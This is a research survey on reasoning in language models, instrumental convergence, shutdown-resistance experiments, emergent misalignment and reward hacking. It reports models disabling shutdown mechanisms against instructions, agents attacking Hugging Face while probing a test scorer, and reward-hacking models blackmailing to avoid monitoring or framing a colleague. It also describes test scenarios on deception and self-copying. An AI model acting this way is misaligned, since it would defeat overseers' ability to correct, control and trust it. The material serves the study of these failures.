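Constantin Venhoff and colleagues argue more broadly, according to Hu and colleagues, that base models can already reason and that reasoning models learn when to do so. Other work in the survey fits this view. The layers that matter most for mathematics seem to be largely settled by the end of pretraining, and reasoning models don't appear to use more of their depth for each token than base models do. If so, reasoning models' improvement would come mainly from writing longer outputs.

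But learning when to use a skill can take more work than learning the skill itself. A student might know how to substitute, factorise and check an answer, yet be unable to solve an equation because they never know which to do next. If base models can do each step but can't choose between them, it is misleading to say that they could reason all along. The smaller Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied had a milder version of this problem, since they had the connection from a planned noun to its article but often failed to use it.

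### The same training in different families

The same reinforcement learning can affect base models very differently, which suggests that not all of them could already reason. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to four habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking, setting sub-goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning, and Llama mostly didn't. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, it matched or overtook Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones if they showed the habits. The researchers also pretrained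 Llama further on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of these habits, and it then improved during reinforcement learning as Qwen had.

These results count against the idea that every model trained on ordinary text will develop the habits to a useful degree. But they also show that training on text is enough to produce the habits, and that Llama's architecture didn't prevent it from learning them. The original difference most likely arose because the two companies had used different training data, though outsiders can't check this.

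*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) reports another difference between the two families. The researchers froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only a steering vector, which they added to the model's activity in a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer produced over half the improvement that full training did, largely by making the model begin its answer with "To". Starting the answer with "To" without using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and therefore more than a third of the gain from full training.

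A two-letter word is unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics, so much of this improvement must come from abilities it already had. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector produced only a modest part of the improvement. It made the word "Step" more likely, and adding that word helped less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Qwen model was a base model specialised in mathematics, while the Llama model was a general model already trained to follow instructions.

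Vectors trained on one model often worked in closely related models. Vectors from the general base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-following version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. The figure was 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. But vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-following version worse. Sinii and colleagues tested transfer only within families, where models share their original pretraining, so these results can't show that separately trained models learn the same thing.

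### How words take on new meanings during reasoning

Blocksworld is the block-stacking puzzle that GPT-4 often failed to solve when researchers changed the words. "Pick up" might become "attack" and "put down" might become "succumb", but the rules stay the same. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) uses the puzzle to study what happens inside a model during a long chain of thought. The main model was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, which solved 96% of ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with the "attack" vocabulary. Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained to reason at length, solved 21% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

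Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 14 more vocabularies and tracked how QwQ represented each action. At regular points in its reasoning, they averaged its internal activity on the word for an action, such as "attack", and subtracted the average for all four actions. They then compared the results across vocabularies. The representations of the different words for picking up a block had little in common at first, but grew more alike as the reasoning continued, until their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Meanwhile, the representations of different actions grew less alike. The researchers call these changing encodings fluid representations.

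The same thing happened in four other models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Each model came to encode the different vocabularies similarly, but the researchers did not compare encodings across models. The models therefore share a process, but not necessarily a representation.

Base models also gave words new meanings from context. When QwQ's own base model read QwQ's reasoning, its representations changed in nearly the same way as QwQ's, only a little more slowly. This ability therefore seems to come from pretraining. Later training led QwQ to write some 16,000 tokens about a puzzle, which gives the new meanings time to form.

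It is less clear whether the new representations help solve the puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues took the representations from late in successful solutions and added them early in new attempts. In the best conditions, accuracy rose by an average of only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. These gains were barely statistically significant, and the researchers had tried several layers and kinds of vector, which made such a result more likely to occur by chance. Subtracting the representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones did. But adding mismatched representations in later layers sometimes helped about as much as adding the right ones.

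The choice of words mattered far more. QwQ solved 47% of puzzles with one set of mystical terms, but only 5% when the actions were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". Those words are related in ordinary use, and their usual meanings may have been harder to override. With random strings of letters, QwQ identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and solved 65%, which suggests that its training data included a version of the renamed puzzle.

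In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a grid. They didn't show models the grid, only long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on it. The models' representations came to reflect the grid. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and had to apply it to a new word. The open models mostly failed, with a best accuracy of about 40%. When the researchers listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored over 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. Leading reasoning models did better, though not reliably. A base model may therefore encode the structure of a new problem without being able to use it, and writing out a chain of thought may partly work around that limitation.

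### Reasoning copied from other models

The most serious confound in this research is distillation, in which developers train a model on text written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that it affects models differently from reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation can therefore give a model reasoning that it would rarely or never have produced on its own. Hu and colleagues found that distillation also brought many new attention heads into use, while reinforcement learning brought in far fewer.

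Ward and colleagues studied backtracking in DeepSeek's Llama model, which was also distilled. It learned to backtrack by imitating R1, so their experiment shows how a Llama model picks up another model's habit, not how reinforcement learning would have produced one. One of the models in which Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated their measurements was a Qwen model also distilled from R1. If both models write "Wait" before changing course, that counts as a single observation because both learned by imitating R1.

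Base models can also learn reasoning from the output of other models. Companies now add worked solutions by earlier models to their pretraining data, and the web contains a growing amount of such text. A recent base model that backtracks may have learned to do so from people who changed their minds in writing, or from a reasoning model's output. Only the first would support the idea that reasoning is a regular pattern in human text.

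Older base models reduce the problem. Llama-3.1 came out in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it can't have learned from that generation's long chains of thought, though its training data may well have included step-by-step answers by earlier chatbots. Training from scratch removes the problem. The letter-puzzle experiments used no other model's text, and the written continuations in the chess experiments came from models that had learned only from human games. Both studies still found that reinforcement learning depended heavily on what the models had learned in pretraining. But letter puzzles and chess are very different from ordinary language. A comparable test in ordinary language would require training two large base models on fully known data, with every machine-written solution removed for one of them, and then applying the same reinforcement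 learning to both.

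## How to test whether instrumental subgoals are learned

Training text written by people makes it hard to tell why a model pursues an instrumental subgoal, just as text written by other models makes it hard to tell where its reasoning came from. People have told stories for decades about computers that won't let anyone switch them off. A language model that resists shutdown may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, but it may also be continuing a familiar story or repeating something that earned rewards in training. Only the first explanation supports the idea that capable models come to share subgoals because the subgoals are useful.

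### Useful for many goals, pursued by many agents

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent agent would want to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources. An agent would get less done if someone dismantled it, whether its goal was to calculate digits of π or make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in 2012 and a definition of instrumental convergence that later authors still quote.

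As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out, Bostrom's definition joins two claims. One is that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals. The other is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them, which doesn't follow. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Tests on AI models bear on the second claim, since they observe what models pursue. (Arguments that AI will disempower humanity need a stronger claim still, about how far agents will go, and a model that resists one shutdown is poor evidence for that.)

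### One end state against three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known formal result. A simple example is an agent at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. The right path leads to a junction with a choice of three other end states. If each of the four end states is given a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always makes the best choice will turn right three times in four.

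The values don't have to be random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers, such as 9, 6, 3 and 1, to the end states, and only six of them put the largest number on the left. Turner and colleagues generalised this result. Roughly, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

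They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from *s*, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The average is taken over possible sets of rewards. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left end state has a power of 0.5 and the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random draws.

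In this framework, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, while there are usually many ways to keep going. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown under most reshufflings of the rewards. For example, Turner and colleagues show that staying alive in Pac-Man tends to be best even when the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

However, "most" here counts sets of rewards, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling. If they reward the left end state, the best agent turns left every time. The theorem also implies that an agent tends not to stay forever at any one spot in the middle of a room, so part of the bias against shutdown is a bias against any single outcome when there are many others.

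A larger gap is that the proofs cover optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, and trained networks are rarely optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further steps. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the theory doesn't require an optimal agent if the agent's goal can be swapped for others in a suitable family. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

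Their argument comes closest to describing real models, but it assumes that training produces an agent with a goal. A network rewarded for reaching an end state on the right may have learned to compare end states, or just to turn right. Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* treats as an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

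### What random desires favour

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out and calculates which choices the agent becomes more likely to make. In a single choice between two acts, neither is more likely. Over a wider range of decisions, he finds three biases, but they don't include most of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

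The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures an act's certainty by √(Σ*P*²), where *P* stands for the probability of each possible outcome. This is 1 for a sure outcome and 0.71 for a coin toss between two. A coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes' values, and averaging random values makes extremes less common, so a coin toss is less likely than a sure outcome to be the best or worst option. If values follow a bell curve, Sia would choose a sure outcome over two separate coin tosses about 37% of the time, and each toss about 32%. This bias gives her no reason to gather resources or improve her mind. Improving her mind might even make the future less predictable.

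Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first change her desires so that she is certain to take *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two random values, and if she changes them, she gets a single random value. Keeping them is better two-thirds of the time.

The third is towards having more choices later. Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. This is the fork with more branches. Gallow denies that this bias amounts to a drive to survive. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires make her more likely to play.

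Turner and colleagues and Gallow therefore disagree more about what to call the result than about the mathematics. Random goals do favour "power" if it means having more options. If it means money, computers or control over people, someone still has to show that these give the agent more of the options that matter to it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI's goals. Developers know something about the goals they train for, and many ordinary tasks go better with more time, money or computing power. But knowing the goal can also make a subgoal less likely. An agent that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be delayed by stopping to acquire resources. Gallow's single decisions also leave out the later benefits that make resources worth having, so only his results on sequences of decisions are directly relevant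 to Bostrom's claim.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but argues that it may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, which would serve nearly any goal.

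### Does an agent have a reason to keep its goal?

Gallow finds keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require it. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose that goal overnight. Suppose she spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button. On the second day she does nothing about the wall, but she no longer wants it blue. According to the paper, she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

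Critics replied in an online discussion of the paper that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and keeping the goal is a necessary step towards getting one. One commenter put the difference into two formulas. An agent could try to maximise

Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ) or Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ is the agent's goal when it decides, and *V*ₜ is whatever goal it has at time *t*. An agent of the first kind presses the button. One of the second kind doesn't need to, and would prefer to switch to a goal so easy that it could hardly fail.

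Southan answered that the argument assumes neither formula. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AIs may keep their goals for other reasons. He claims only that an agent that drops a goal isn't irrational. This does little to challenge forecasts of what AI models will do, because a model may protect its goals whether or not rationality requires it. The exchange is still useful for designing tests, since it shows that two agents can both be said to have a goal and yet respond very differently to an offer to change that goal.

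### Three places a subgoal could come from

Researchers should be able to change the experiment and tell from how the model's behaviour changes whether it worked out a subgoal from the task, copied it from text about AI or learned it as a rewarded habit.

| Change | Worked out from the task | Copied from text | Rewarded in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the subgoal useless | It stops | It continues if the scene still resembles a story about AI | It continues if the scene resembles training |
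| Describe the same situation in plainer words | Little change | It becomes rarer | Little change, unless the old wording resembled training |
| Remove text about misbehaving AI from pretraining | Little change | It becomes rarer | Little change |
| Stop rewarding it in training | Little change | Little change | It becomes rarer |

A hypothetical test could combine the first two changes. A model is given a set of problems and later receives a shutdown notice, which arrives before it has finished in half the runs and after it has finished in the other half. Within each group, half the notices read "you will be shut down for ever" and the rest read "this session will now close". If the model interferes in 40% of runs with problems left and 5% of runs without, whatever the wording, it is responding to what the task requires. If it interferes in 40% of runs with the dramatic notice and 5% with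 the plain one, whether or not it has finished, it is responding to the story that the dramatic wording suggests.

Thorstad describes a clear case of a rewarded habit in a simpler agent, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. Collecting keys was a useful step, but the agent learned to pursue it for its own sake. Where there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Anyone who tested it only where keys were scarce could have mistaken this habit for a sensible subgoal.

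The explanations are harder to separate in language models. A model may have learned from text that fictional AIs resist shutdown and why they do, and may then apply that reasoning to a new task. This is similar to the procedural knowledge that Ruis and colleagues traced to pretraining documents. Removing the text would then weaken the behaviour even though the model works it out each time. Refusal training can also hide a subgoal without removing it, so the absence of the behaviour is weak evidence that the model never learned the subgoal.

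### What one model writes at different stages of training

Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It contains 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second model judges each response.

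The scenarios measure only what a model writes, because any deception it proposes is not carried out. Some also hint at the behaviour they test for. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and it must list its planned actions, including any that "humans may not immediately notice". In another, it reports on a delayed project to a boss who may replace it and cares only about results. A model could score highly on prompts like these because it is good at recognising what they hint at.

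*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on the 76 scenarios. The model's developers had released versions from throughout its later training, which started with fine-tuning. Next came preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

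| Version of the model | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the behaviour rises during preference training and early reinforcement learning, then falls below its starting level. The evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the rise is weak. The five versions tested before step 200 averaged 37.1%, slightly lower than after preference training alone. The rate at step 200 is well above the rates for the versions on either side, but this peak may be mostly noise, because the test had only 76 scenarios and the 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 58%.

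The later fall is better supported. Between fine-tuning and the final version, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental responses and three started. If the model hadn't changed, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for the fall, but all are below 0.05. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages. The smaller model's average score fell much less than its rate, from 0.303 to 0.224, so some responses moved from just above the cut-off to just below it.

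A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 68.75% of responses, with a low of 55.3% at step 200 and a high of 88.2% for the final version. The agreement is probably weaker than these figures imply. GPT-4o found no instrumental behaviour in 88.2% of the final version's responses, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with it exactly as often as Gemini did. Such a judge would also match Gemini's agreement rate exactly for ten of the 16 versions, and to within three responses for the other six. The average difference between the two judges' scores is also nearly the same as GPT-4o's average score. Gemini therefore seems to have found almost no instrumental behaviour at any stage, in which case the evidence for the trend comes from GPT-4o alone.

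The length limit could also matter. The researchers cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write far more than that before settling on an answer. If later versions reasoned for longer, some of their responses may have ended before they reached a plan. Comparing response lengths across versions would help check this.

To test the effect of wording, Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 scenarios as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral. They also marked which scenarios served a social good and which presented people as obstacles. Together these labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and removing a pattern linked to harmful tone left the fall unchanged. But the harmful and neutral prompts also described different situations, so it would be better to write each scenario in both tones.

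*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) adds one of two short endings to each scenario. One is meant to encourage instrumental behaviour, and the other requires openness and forbids the model to deceive people, resist shutdown or copy itself. The paper measures the difference in the rate of instrumental behaviour between the two endings. This is a good measure of how easily a user could steer a model, but it is weak evidence of where the behaviour comes from, because a model that follows instructions should respond to a direct ban in all three cases.

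The OLMo-3 results count against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always brings more instrumental behaviour. But the training rewarded correct answers, which did little to encourage the model to seek resources or avoid shutdown. Reinforcement learning may also have made such responses less likely without removing what produces them, much as it can make existing reasoning more reliable without adding to it. Neither the study nor the benchmark compares scenarios in which a subgoal is useful with matching ones in which it isn't, so the results don't show whether the model ever worked out the behaviour for itself.

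### What models do when a shutdown is coming

Shutdown experiments measure what models do instead of what they say they plan to do. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reports that several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to interfere. In some conditions, models did so in up to 97% of runs.

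Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models' instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. When they re-ran an early version of the experiment and told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the models they tested stopped resisting.

This makes it unlikely that those models had a strong drive to survive whatever they were told, but it doesn't rule out an instrumental subgoal. A model that resisted shutdown because it had reasoned that staying on would help it do its task would also stop resisting once the instructions put the shutdown first, since staying on would no longer help it do what it was asked. A habit of finishing tasks could produce the same result, because training rewards models both for finishing work and for following clear instructions.

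Palisade's researchers found that resistance also depended on how clearly the instruction to allow shutdown stood out and how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's own survival was at stake. A model that resisted only to finish its problems should ignore the suggestion about survival, which has no bearing on them. Its effect suggests that models draw partly on what they have read about AI, or that they place some value on their own survival. Repeating the experiment with the shutdown arriving after the last problem would help separate these explanations from a concern with the task.

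The same difficulty arose outside this kind of experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. This looks like an instrumental subgoal, because knowing how a scorer works helps with any task that has one. But models trained by reinforcement learning are scored for much of their training, and many could have picked up a habit of studying the scorer because doing so was rewarded. To distinguish a subgoal from a habit, researchers could fully explain the scoring to similar agents at the start, which would make further investigation useless, and see whether they investigate anyway.

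### Changing what models read about AI

The most direct way to test for copying is to change the text a model learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that differed in how much it discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions noticeably more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

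Because the researchers controlled the pretraining data, this is much better evidence for copying than any comparison between released models. It means that two companies' models may resist shutdown in the same way because both have read the same stories, and their agreement would then say little about what capable agents in general come to want. (Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment.)

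However, the tests covered many kinds of misaligned choices and didn't check whether the models pursued subgoals only when those subgoals were useful. Models of this size are also fairly weak at working out long plans. If a more capable model can work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, changing what it has read may make less difference. Someone could test this by training models of several sizes on each version of the data and giving them tasks in which resisting shutdown sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. If subgoals come from working out what a task needs, larger models should show a bigger difference between how often they resist shutdown when it helps and when it doesn't, even if they have never read about an AI refusing to be switched off.

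## How to predict which behaviours training will produce

Most of the tests described so far need a finished model, but developers have to choose the data and rewards beforehand. They can ask four questions to predict whether training will produce a given behaviour.

1. Do many training tasks require it? Addition helps with bills, dates and physics problems, while planning a rhyme helps only with verse.
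2. How many other solutions score equally well? If memorised routes earn full marks, the score gives no reason to expect a network that searches.
3. Does the data tie it to something else that training changes? A developer who trains one habit may get others along with it.
4. Does later training reward or penalise it? In OLMo-3-7B-Think, for example, instrumental responses were less common after reinforcement learning than before it.

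The second question has a mathematical version. In Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of a network's weights by how well it explains the data, the solution with the lowest value of

*n* × ℓ + λ × log *n*

is the most probable, roughly speaking. Here *n* is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average error, and λ measures its complexity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this to explain how training could settle on a simple but misaligned solution (one that pursues something the developers didn't intend), even if the intended solution fits the data better. Suppose the intended solution has an error 0.01 lower but a complexity 20 higher. The simple solution then stays ahead until there are nearly 20,000 examples. If the two fit equally well, it stays ahead however much data there is.

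Real networks don't learn by Bayesian inference, so the formula is only a guide. But Liam Carroll and colleagues saw a similar sequence in small transformers. The models first approached a simple general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the training examples.

### How one bad habit spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the flaws alone can't have caused it.

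Emergent misalignment appeared in only a minority of the answers Betley and colleagues sampled. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the rate was 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car advice and then asked for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice in the same subjects didn't have this effect. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect the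 training drew on a representation the model already had.

A model trained on bad advice about cars can learn to give harmful answers on every subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that, judging by efficiency and stability, this general solution is much easier to learn than the narrow one of giving bad advice only about cars. This makes sense if giving harmful answers everywhere takes less machinery than detecting the subject and giving them only there. Both solutions fit the training data equally well because it contains only car questions, and when the fit is equal, the formula always favours the simpler solution.

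Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which control how large the weight updates are at each stage. No run learned the advice equally well while staying meaningfully better aligned on other subjects. They changed only the schedule, though. Adding good answers on other subjects to the training data would penalise the general solution directly. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Julian Minder and colleagues that researchers should mix in such data because narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training.

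*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The resulting models looked aligned on standard tests. But a system prompt about coding made them give misaligned answers, and they did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. The added examples had taught the models to behave well only in some contexts, so a developer who relied on the standard tests would have missed the problem.

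### Shared directions, different symptoms

Nadaf looked for the source of the effect in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. The answer was the same both times, so any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects.

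Deleting these shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The model therefore already had a representation of a reckless speaker, and fine-tuning used it. However, deleting the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to give bad advice without becoming more broadly misaligned.

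Models fine-tuned on different subjects also become similar internally. Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 between their directions, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how much each head contributed to that copy's misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five in all three copies.

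They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. In the medical model they fell only from 38.9% to 22.9%, and replacing random heads instead lowered them to 33.5%. The test used nine prompts.

These copies started from the same weights, so their use of the same heads isn't very surprising. Separately trained families provide better evidence for convergence. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active in every misaligned version they examined, and steering away from it suppressed the misalignment. This resembles the Qwen result, although the two studies used different methods and didn't compare the models directly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure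 code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

Predicting that misalignment will spread is easier than predicting what form it will take. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment showed very different mixes of these behaviours, so a developer who knew only the rate couldn't tell whether to expect lies or dangerous instructions.

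They also fine-tuned control models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. In other studies, the control models also gave some misaligned answers. In Nadaf's own runs, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, but the same kind of code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original result. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website, even the most popular answers produced some broad misalignment, though the least popular produced more. Some of what looks like emergent misalignment may therefore be ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

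How far a trained behaviour spreads to other tasks can also depend on the pretraining data. In an artificial set of tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how often pretraining included the behaviour that fine-tuning would later encourage. When pretraining included it more often, fine-tuning on a hard task spread the behaviour further. The ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. When the fine-tuning task was easy, the pretraining data made little difference. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data could therefore be badly wrong.

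Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations of emergent misalignment: a persona that was already in the model, the intention that the training data implies, and the training process itself. Researchers have supported each with different models and data, so we can't yet choose between them. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data produced more broad misalignment when it covered four subjects than the subjects' separate effects would predict. This favours the first two explanations, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of the adviser's character or intention than the same amount of bad advice on one.

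### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that learned to do this in coding exercises went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the result at Redwood Research with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B:

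1. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that the tests expected wrong answers.
2. A system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run.
3. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for passing. In the runs that learned to cheat, the model was cheating almost every time after 24 training steps.
4. They tested the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could get a bigger role for itself by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague.

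Misalignment rose as cheating became more common, and it didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this exercise, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't. Both versions rewarded the same cheating, so the reward alone doesn't determine how far a behaviour generalises.

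Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then defended this view in interviews and debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Similar documents did succeed in teaching a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical opinions. Overriding a link that the model has already learned from ordinary text seems to be much harder. A model's stated opinions are also a poor basis for predicting the effects of training.

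These results don't hold everywhere. When Wang and colleagues trained models on reward hacking in real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

### Quirks that run in the family

Emergent misalignment spreads through associations that make sense to people. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that habits can also pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they gave a teacher model a preference for cats and had it write sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes developed the same preference.

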